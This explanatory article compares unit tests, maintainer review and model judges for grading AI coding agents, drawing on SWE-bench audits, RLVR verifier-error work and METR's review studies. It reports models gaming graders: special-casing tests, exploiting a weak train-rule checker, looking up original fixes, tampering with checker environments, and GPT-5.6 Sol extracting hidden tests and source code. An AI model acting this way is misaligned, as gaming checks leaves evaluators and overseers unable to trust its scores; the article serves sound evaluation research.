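# Grading AI capability tasks by human review and model judges instead of automatic tests

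## How capability tasks are graded, and what goes wrong with automatic tests

A capability evaluation measures how well an AI system can do some kind of work, such as fixing software or writing a report. Evaluators set a task, let the system attempt it and grade the result. The systems are now mostly agents, which are language models that work on a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. An agent's run produces an outcome, which is the state of the files or database when the agent stops, and a transcript, which is the full record of its messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results. The transcript may not match the outcome. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

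Most agent evaluations use programs to grade the work. These programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they make mistakes more often than one might expect, and models trained against them can learn to pass the tests without doing the task. People or another language model can grade the work instead.

### One bug, three graders

Anthropic's guide outlines a coding task that works well for comparing grading methods. The agent has to fix a login bug that lets visitors into a website when they leave the password field empty.

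A programmatic checker is code that scores the answer automatically. Here it would be two small programs, called unit tests. One tries to log in with an empty password and the other with no password value at all, and the agent passes if the site refuses both. The tests run in seconds, and anyone who reruns them gets the same result.

A human reviewer, say an engineer who looks after the site, would read the change itself. Does it close the hole at its source, or only on one of the pages that lead there? Did the agent copy a block of code that already existed elsewhere? This is holistic review: a person's overall judgement of whether a piece of work is acceptable, beyond any fixed list of tests. (Maintainers of real projects do turn down code that has passed every test.)

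A model judge is a language model that grades another model's work. It usually uses a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted. For the login bug, the criteria might be that the fix covers every route to the login, that the code follows the project's conventions, and that the agent ran the existing tests before it finished. The judge reads the change, the transcript or both, and scores each criterion. An unseen rubric is one whose text the evaluators withhold from the agent.

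In Anthropic's comparison, code-based graders are fast and reproducible but can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model judges can grade open-ended work, but their grades vary between runs and need to be calibrated against those of human experts, whose grading is slow and expensive. Evaluators can combine these methods. For coding tasks, they typically use unit tests to check correctness and a model judge with a rubric to assess quality.

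All three can accept bad work (a false pass) or reject good work (a false fail). The two login tests could produce either error. One agent might write code that rejects only the two tested inputs, and it would pass even though a password consisting of a single space still logs the user in. Another might fix the login completely but raise an error with a different name from the one the tests check for, and its code would fail.

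### How often the tests are wrong

The best evidence comes from the SWE-bench benchmark and its successors. The original version, from 2023, takes resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the pull request (the code change) that resolved it, and the benchmark grades an agent's fix with the tests from that pull request. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The others check that nothing else has broken. The agent gets the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests.

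The developers who wrote those tests were checking one particular change, not defining what every correct solution must do. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating checkers automatically, reports that the screening flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and that OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. From the rest, OpenAI drew a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified, which AI developers treated for some time as the standard measure of coding ability.

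Even this expert screening missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found material flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

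A task from the code-analysis tool pylint has the first kind of flaw. The issue is a request for type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developer chose that doesn't appear in the issue, so many valid solutions crash before any checks run. A task from the mathematics library sympy has the second. The original pull request fixed three separate issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives a description of only one. As a result, models often fixed that issue correctly but still failed the tests.

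The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems. The flawed problems among them (about 82) make up roughly 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, as it notes on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so it was bound to find mostly false fails. Tests that are too lenient would be among the problems that o3 solved every time, which nobody reviewed. Zhang and colleagues cite separate work that looked for lenient tests and found that 26 of the 500 problems had tests that accepted wrong patches.

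In the same post, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. Less than five months later, it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Those tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In the first, investigator agents ran tests and explored each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers assessed each task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. The first review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the second judged 249 broken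 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so the true figure may be higher.

This time the auditors also counted tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, the largest gap between them. A single bad test can also reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from the flipt project, whose developers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails and one that reproduces the bug passes.

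Other auditors also found that the problem is large, though some of them have a commercial interest. Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, found wrong verdicts on about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro trials it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Zhang and colleagues vetted official checkers before relying on them and report defects in the checkers for six benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the official checkers erred more often by accepting wrong solutions than by rejecting correct ones.

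The mix of false fails and false passes that an audit finds probably depends a lot on where the auditors look. False fails get noticed because someone eventually asks why a capable model keeps failing, whereas false passes look like success and people seldom investigate them. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, a 2026 paper on having agents rebuild defunct software, reports 28 defects in its own test suite, of which 24 were false fails and 2 were false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

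### Measuring a model and training one

How much these errors matter depends on what the grader is for. People use graders either to measure what a finished model can do or to train a model, with the grader's verdict as the reward it learns from.

The damage to measurement can be modest. *Benchmarks as Software* audits Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean no change). The original benchmark had therefore ranked the agents roughly correctly but understated how capable they were.

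Grading errors do more harm in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task many times. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. A false fail therefore trains the policy to avoid something that worked, while a false pass trains it to repeat something that didn't. The more often the policy repeats that mistake, the more often training reinforces it.

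Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put this into simple algebra. Let p be the share of attempts that the checker accepts, and q the share of those accepted attempts that are in fact wrong. Then the share of attempts that are correct is p(1 − q). Training pushes p up, and the reward does not depend on q at all. Suppose that p rises from 50% to 70% over a run while q rises from 10% to 50%. The reward curve looks excellent, yet correct answers have fallen from 45% of attempts to 35%. In general correctness falls, even as reward rises, whenever

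p · (dq/dt) > (1 − q) · (dp/dt),

that is, whenever the loss from accepted answers turning wrong outweighs the gain from more answers being accepted. This is reward hacking: raising the score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure.

The paper also proves that the complete record of a training run, including every prompt, answer, reward and gradient, has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. This is because correctness never enters the process that generates the record. No monitor that relies on the record alone can tell the two situations apart, so someone has to check a sample of answers in some other way. The paper's model is idealised (training runs in continuous time, and the checker never rejects a correct answer), but this result does not seem to depend on either simplification.

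*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) shows that training against a weak automatic checker can teach a model to exploit it. The tasks describe toy trains, state which ones go east, and ask for the rule, for instance that a train goes east if it carries a red car. The weak checker confirms only that the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the labels (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west) without finding any rule. A stricter checker renames the trains and applies the answer again, which makes a list of names fail while a real rule still works. The researchers trained two copies of the same base model, one against each checker. In the copy trained against the weak checker, a gap between the scores from the two checkers opened midway through training and kept widening, while in the other copy it stayed near zero. Among released models, the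 RLVR-trained GPT-5 family and Olmo 3 used the listing trick, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts in the literature of whether RLVR creates such behaviour. In one, RLVR is robust to false passes, and any hacking was already present in the base model. In the other, training actively amplifies hacking. Part of the disagreement may be about different kinds of error. Random errors give a policy no consistent flaw to exploit, but the train checker errs in the same way every time, and so do tests that never try a password made of spaces.

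For coding agents there is evidence of the second, worse kind. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained a coding model on test results with and without a monitor that read each transcript and penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. Without the monitor, 28.6% of attempts across three versions of SWE-bench passed the tests and used a shortcut. The pass rate could stay high late in training while solutions without shortcuts fell away sharply. With the monitor, the share of passes by shortcut dropped to 0.6%, and passes without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. (The same kind of monitor supplied both the penalty and the count, so a policy that had learned to slip past it would look clean too.)

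The Qwen Team also propose comparing graders as sources of reward by how well they scale, how faithful they are to what people want, and how robust they are when a policy is optimized against them. In their view, unit tests scale well and are fairly robust but check only a small part of what people want, model judges scale well and are faithful but can be exploited, and human experts are faithful and robust but do not scale. Given the 28.6% figure, "fairly robust" seems to overstate the reliability of tests. Still, they reasonably warn that model judges have their own weaknesses, which a policy can also learn to exploit.

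### What hiding the test achieves

One obvious defence is to keep the grading secret. An agent can special-case a test, for example, by writing a program that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer for that input alone, but it has to know or guess the test to do so.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how much hiding tests reduces cheating. They altered tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description, and instructed agents to follow the description. No honest solution can pass such a test, so every pass is a cheat. When the tests were visible, GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these impossible tasks. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable benchmark, presumably because honest agents use visible tests to work out what the task requires. Letting agents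 read the tests but not edit them restored the honest scores and stopped agents from rewriting the tests, though not from special-casing them.

A comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, also suggests that models hack their reward more often when they can see how they are scored, though the evidence is less conclusive. *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces METR's findings that o3 hacked its reward in 30.4% of runs on one set of research tasks, RE-Bench, and in 0.7% of runs on a broader set, HCAST. On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function. But those tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the visible scoring function is only one possible explanation for the gap.

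Keeping tests secret gives only limited protection. The SWE-bench tests were always hidden from the agent, but the projects behind them are public, and models have been trained on them. OpenAI describes a task from the web framework Django whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Some exploits require no knowledge of the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite one that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official checkers ran inside an environment that the agent could modify, and they accepted whatever results it produced.

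Hiding the test or rubric should also help less in training than in measurement. An agent being measured gets only one or a few attempts, while a policy in training makes thousands and receives a reward after each one. Those rewards gradually reveal what the grader accepts, even if the policy never sees the test or rubric itself.

### Comparing one grader with another

When people or model judges replace automatic tests, there is usually no answer key to check their verdicts against. The common substitute is to have two graders assess the same work and measure their agreement rate, which is the share of items on which they give the same verdict.

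Agreement flatters graders when most of the verdicts go one way, since two graders who each pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which two graders would agree if each kept its own overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. It equals the product of their pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

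Suppose two graders each judge the same 100 agent runs, and their disagreements split evenly in both directions.

| | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of verdicts | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Mostly passes | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

In the first case each grader passes 50 runs, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the second case each passes 90, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The second pair agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are judging the same thing. If a grader who passes every run without reading it replaced one of them, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would drop to zero.

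Kappa does not show which of two graders is right, and it barely depends on whether the errors are false passes or false fails. Suppose that in the first case one grader is an expert whose verdicts are correct, and that all 20 disagreements are bad runs that the other grader passed. Kappa is then 0.62, slightly higher than before, although a third of the bad runs (20 of 60) now pass. False passes are about the worst errors to overlook in a grader that will supply reward, so the false-pass and false-fail rates need to be reported alongside kappa.

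The *Veritas* experiments show the same thing, but with errors in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues had language models write new programmatic checkers from the task alone, without seeing any solution. They then compared the checkers' verdicts with those of official tests they had already vetted, counting a missing verdict as wrong. With the underlying model held fixed, their best system reached a kappa of 0.79 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. The kappa alone does not show that the problem on Terminal-Bench was mostly excessive strictness. The generated checkers accepted only 45% of the benchmark's own reference solutions.

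## Maintainers reviewing code that had passed the tests

Maintainers, the people who run an open-source project, already grade code by hand. A contributor opens a pull request, and one or more maintainers read it and either merge it or ask for changes. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), which summarises earlier research on code review, they consider whether a change fits the project's conventions, design and architecture as well as whether it works, and acceptance depends partly on the contributor's reputation. Unit tests measure almost nothing beyond whether the code works. METR has twice compared agents' test results with reviewers' opinions of the same code, first with its own staff as reviewers and then with maintainers.

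### Eighteen issues, and nothing ready to merge

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, succeeded about half the time on automatically scored tasks that take a person an hour. Yet in a randomised trial where many tasks were about that long, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The automatic scores may have overstated the model's ability. METR checked this idea on 18 issues from the trial in its *Research Update* from August 2025.

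Fifteen of the issues came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. Each issue had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours to fix, with an average of 1.3 hours. For each one, METR rebuilt the project as it stood before the human fix and gave it to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with basic tools for viewing files, editing them and running commands. The agent wasn't shown the tests from the human fix. It had internet access, and METR discarded several runs in which it found the human's pull request on GitHub.

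The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand, skipping three tasks for lack of time. The reviewers counted a submission as mergeable only if it had none of five kinds of failure, and all 15 had at least one.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
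| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Linting automatically checks code for style errors and likely mistakes. Every submission had at least three of the five problems. Apart from problems with core functionality, which the tests are meant to catch, the problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed.

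One stdlib-js issue was a request for a function that slices a string without cutting an emoji in half. The agent's version passed all 26 test cases and, in METR's judgement, did the same thing as the human's. But the agent wrote its own code for counting characters when the library already had a function for that, added unnecessary type checks, and fell short on tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. A submission to the hypothesis library failed two of its tests because it ignored custom settings that users had registered, and METR estimated that fixing it would take 20 minutes. Under test-based scoring, the first submission gets full marks and the second gets zero, though they were almost equally close to being usable.

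The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across all 15 submissions. For the four that passed the tests, it averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original job took. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human's, without asking the developers who wrote the original.

None of the submissions was mergeable, but this is limited evidence about patches that pass the tests, because only four of them did. Even if half of such patches were mergeable, all four would fail review one time in sixteen. METR's reviewers also knew they were reading an agent's work. Nobody applied the same five criteria to the human pull requests, so we don't know how many of those would also have failed.

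### Blind review by the projects' own maintainers

A larger study from March, METR (2026), avoided most of these faults. The Decoder names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They recruited four maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality.

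The AI patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, set back to its state when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches. The counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests, and the other 31 seem to be failing patches from a pilot and a later check, which METR left out of its main analysis. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They knew that some of the pull requests came from people, but not which ones.

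For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR also asked how long each review took but didn't report the times in its write-up.

METR scored each model by counting the patches that passed the tests and that a maintainer accepted. It assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. After METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were, these scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the scores from the tests alone (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

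Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly four in ten of the passing patches, or nearly six in ten after the adjustment. METR's headline is that about half of the passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment, which is a slightly higher share than this arithmetic suggests.

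METR also converted the scores into time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers, and GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2. These estimates are uncertain because SWE-bench gives task lengths only in broad ranges and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. The maintainer-graded horizons also appear to use the maintainers' raw decisions. If so, they are probably too low, because even the human patches succeeded only 68% of the time by that standard.

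### Why maintainers turned down working code

Some of the code that maintainers rejected did not work. Maintainers could say that a patch failed to fix the issue or contained bugs, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor (such as being verbose or not following the project's standards). Patches rejected for bugs or breakage are ordinary false passes. Only the quality complaints concern problems that behavioural tests are not meant to catch.

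The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed despite faults in their core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches had passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

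A maintainer's complaint about code quality can have practical grounds. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark built by Cognition, a company that sells the coding agent Devin. The task is to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where warnings go, only the first line will move. The maintainer who set the task considers this grounds for rejecting the patch, and no test that compares current output could detect the problem.

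Maintainers also leave pull requests unmerged for reasons that have little to do with the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 fixes by five coding agents in real projects, and links non-merging to workflow and timing as well as to failing tests and incomplete fixes. METR's set-up removes most of the effects of workflow and timing, along with the contributor's reputation, so its reviews are a cleaner measure of the code than a project's own merge record would be.

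### The human patches that maintainers rejected

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Taken alone, this could mean that the human code was bad, that standards had since risen, or that maintainers disagree with each other. METR thinks the final stage before a merge depends heavily on personal judgement, since the maintainers rated the average human patch 90% of the way to mergeable.

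METR corrected for this by dividing every score by the score of the human patches. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's normalised score is 34/68, or 50%. All of the human patches pass the tests, so the test scores don't change.

This works only under certain assumptions. Let a be the share of a model's patches that deserve merging, r the share of good patches that reviewers wrongly reject, and s the share of bad patches that they wrongly accept. Reviewers then accept a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s of the model's patches. If all the human patches are good, reviewers accept 1 − r of those. Dividing one by the other gives

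normalised score = a + (1 − a) · s / (1 − r).

The result equals a, the quantity of interest, only if reviewers never accept bad patches and r is the same for AI and human patches.

Reviewers sometimes accept bad patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged patches that coding agents had written to make software faster, and found that 9 brought no significant gain or made it slower. If METR's maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, a model with 40% good patches would get a normalised score of about 49%. Such errors raise the models' scores, so the true gap would be wider than 24 points.

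Stricter review of AI patches could have the opposite effect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers about changes that had already passed a project's automatic checks. When the change added tests, 79.5% said they would probably accept it without further explanation if a human had written it, and 61.5% said they would if an AI had. METR's maintainers did not know who had written each patch, but METR admits that they might have guessed from the style or recognised a human patch that their project had merged years before. In either case, r would be higher for AI patches, and the normalised scores would be too low.

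This bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If every AI patch that passed the tests were good, the maintainers would have wrongly rejected about 60% of good AI patches while rejecting 32% of the human ones. METR's error bars also leave out sampling error in the baseline, so they understate the uncertainty. With 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the normalised gap between about 16 and 30 points.

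METR's robustness check depends less on the maintainer's final decision to accept or reject a patch. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable, a threshold that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. So the maintainers' pickiness over finishing touches explains some of the rejections, but most of the gap between the review and test scores remains without it.

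METR divided the scikit-learn patches at random between that project's two maintainers and reports no agreement rate or kappa for them. The closest measure of reliability is the 68% figure, which compares the decisions of today's maintainers with those of the maintainers who originally merged the code. But the earlier maintainers had usually seen a patch improve over several rounds of comments.

### Whether the gap is growing

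If the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements widens as models improve, progress on benchmarks increasingly overstates progress in practice. METR found some evidence of this. Between the oldest and newest of the five models, normalised merge scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But the standard error is 5.5, and the result changes a good deal depending on how the data are divided.

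| Comparison (standard errors in brackets) | Gap between tests and maintainers, in points | How much slower the maintainers' scores rose, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, normalised | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, not normalised | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5, normalised | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, normalised | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
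| Sphinx only, normalised | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, normalised | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but the trend reverses in scikit-learn and nearly vanishes when METR leaves out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark when it came out. METR treats the trend as weak evidence, which seems right.

A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, goes further with the same data and concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares several fits to the merge rates by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its rate from the others. A flat line had the smallest squared error (0.0100), ahead of a single step (0.0117) and a steady rise (0.0129). Five noisy points cannot support the post's conclusion, because a flat line has the fewest parameters to estimate and will often predict best even when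 the true rate is rising. People who replied added that the five models mix flagships with cheaper versions and leave out later models that many programmers found much better. A yes-or-no merge rate also misses some progress, such as Claude Opus 4's shift from patches that failed the tests to patches that needed only tidying.

### Objections to the comparison

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request after the maintainer comments on it. METR accepts this, says the study does not reveal a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The merge rate understates how useful an agent is to someone who works alongside it and can ask for the missing documentation. But a single attempt is the right thing to measure for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended.

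The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the service that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on every pull request. METR could not keep it running on such old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR lists this as a limitation, and normalising only partly corrects for it, because the human patches had presumably been through those checks when they were new and the AI patches had not. METR also made allowances that favoured the agents. It deleted their leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a problem in all four passing submissions in the August study.

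METR pointed out in August that large, mature projects have unusually strict standards. Plenty of other software is held to lower ones. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the agent pull requests it studied, including many that introduced new style warnings. But a merge often involves no independent review. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined 2,019 pull requests made with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In 95% of cases the author merged their own request, and in 90% no other account had approved it. When a leading model became unavailable and its share of the work fell from 82% to under 1%, the merge rate hardly changed. These high merge rates therefore don't contradict METR's result, but they do suggest that much agent-written code is never reviewed by anyone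 as demanding as METR's reviewers.

The panel of four maintainers was small, and only one of them reviewed the pytest patches. The gap is more than twice as wide for pytest as for scikit-learn, which could reflect the project's standards or that reviewer's own strictness. METR responds that the gap appears in all three projects, and that the models' test scores on these 95 issues closely match their scores on the full benchmark. It also checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they reviewed different models' patches for the same issue, and found no effect.

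METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which looks riskier given OpenAI's findings on tests that reject correct solutions. METR checked this assumption on failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one, or 3.7%. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. However, METR had not chosen those patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. By a rough calculation, a rate that high would halve the normalised gap.

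### What is known about newer models

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and METR warns that later models might do better. Nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with models from 2026. In the nearest substitutes, programs and model judges apply written criteria based on maintainers' standards.

Cognition's FrontierCode is the most thorough of these. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They marked a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch earns a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Unit tests check behaviour, and a model judge assesses qualities such as readability. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. In June 2026 Lu and colleagues reported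 that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 of the benchmark and 45.5% on a new version with larger tasks and stricter criteria. The June and October figures are not strictly comparable, because version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. Still, the rise is probably too large to come from the rules alone. Snorkel AI (2026) reports a "tasteful" solve rate on a similar benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, where three models tied for first place at 34.7% in July.

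These scores suggest that even leading models from 2026 often miss what maintainers ask for, but they are not merge rates and should not be compared with METR's. Cognition has a commercial interest in showing that coding agents still need work, and no maintainer looks at the patches its graders score. The June results also lack a human baseline like METR's 68%, which matters because the reference solution differs from the code the project merged in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0. Until someone grades those merged pull requests by the same criteria, it will be hard to tell how far a score of 45.5% falls below that of the projects' own contributors.

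## Reading transcripts to tell success from cheating

Evaluators can keep their automatic tests and have a reviewer read the transcript to decide whether each pass should count. An agent that passes the tests for a login bug may have fixed the bug, or it may have found the tests and written code just to pass them. The transcript will often show which, because it includes the steps the agent took, while a maintainer who reviews the patch sees only the finished code.

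After evaluators find cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that decision changed the result more than twentyfold.

### One model, three time horizons

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the agent on the whole set, scores the runs automatically, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. If t is the length of a task and h is the time horizon, the curve has the form

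chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR handled cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It calculated the time horizon under three rules for handling cheating.

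| What happens to a detected cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| It counts as a failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| It counts as a success | over 270 hours | not published |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, under the usual rule, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheats counted as successes, it would be far ahead of both.

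The upper figures are so extreme partly because the suite has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR regards any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Discarding the runs that cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, which tells us little except that the data barely constrained the curve from above.

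GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too much for METR's test to settle whether it was capable enough to be dangerous, so METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

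### What each rule assumes

The choice of rule can have a large effect. For example, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which two are honest successes, two are honest failures and six are cheats that passed the tests.

| Rule | Successes / runs counted | Success rate | Cheated runs the agent could have completed honestly, if the rate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats count as failures | 2 / 10 | 20% | 0 of 6 |
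| Cheats are left out | 2 / 4 | 50% | 3 of 6 |
| Cheats count as successes | 8 / 10 | 80% | 6 of 6 |

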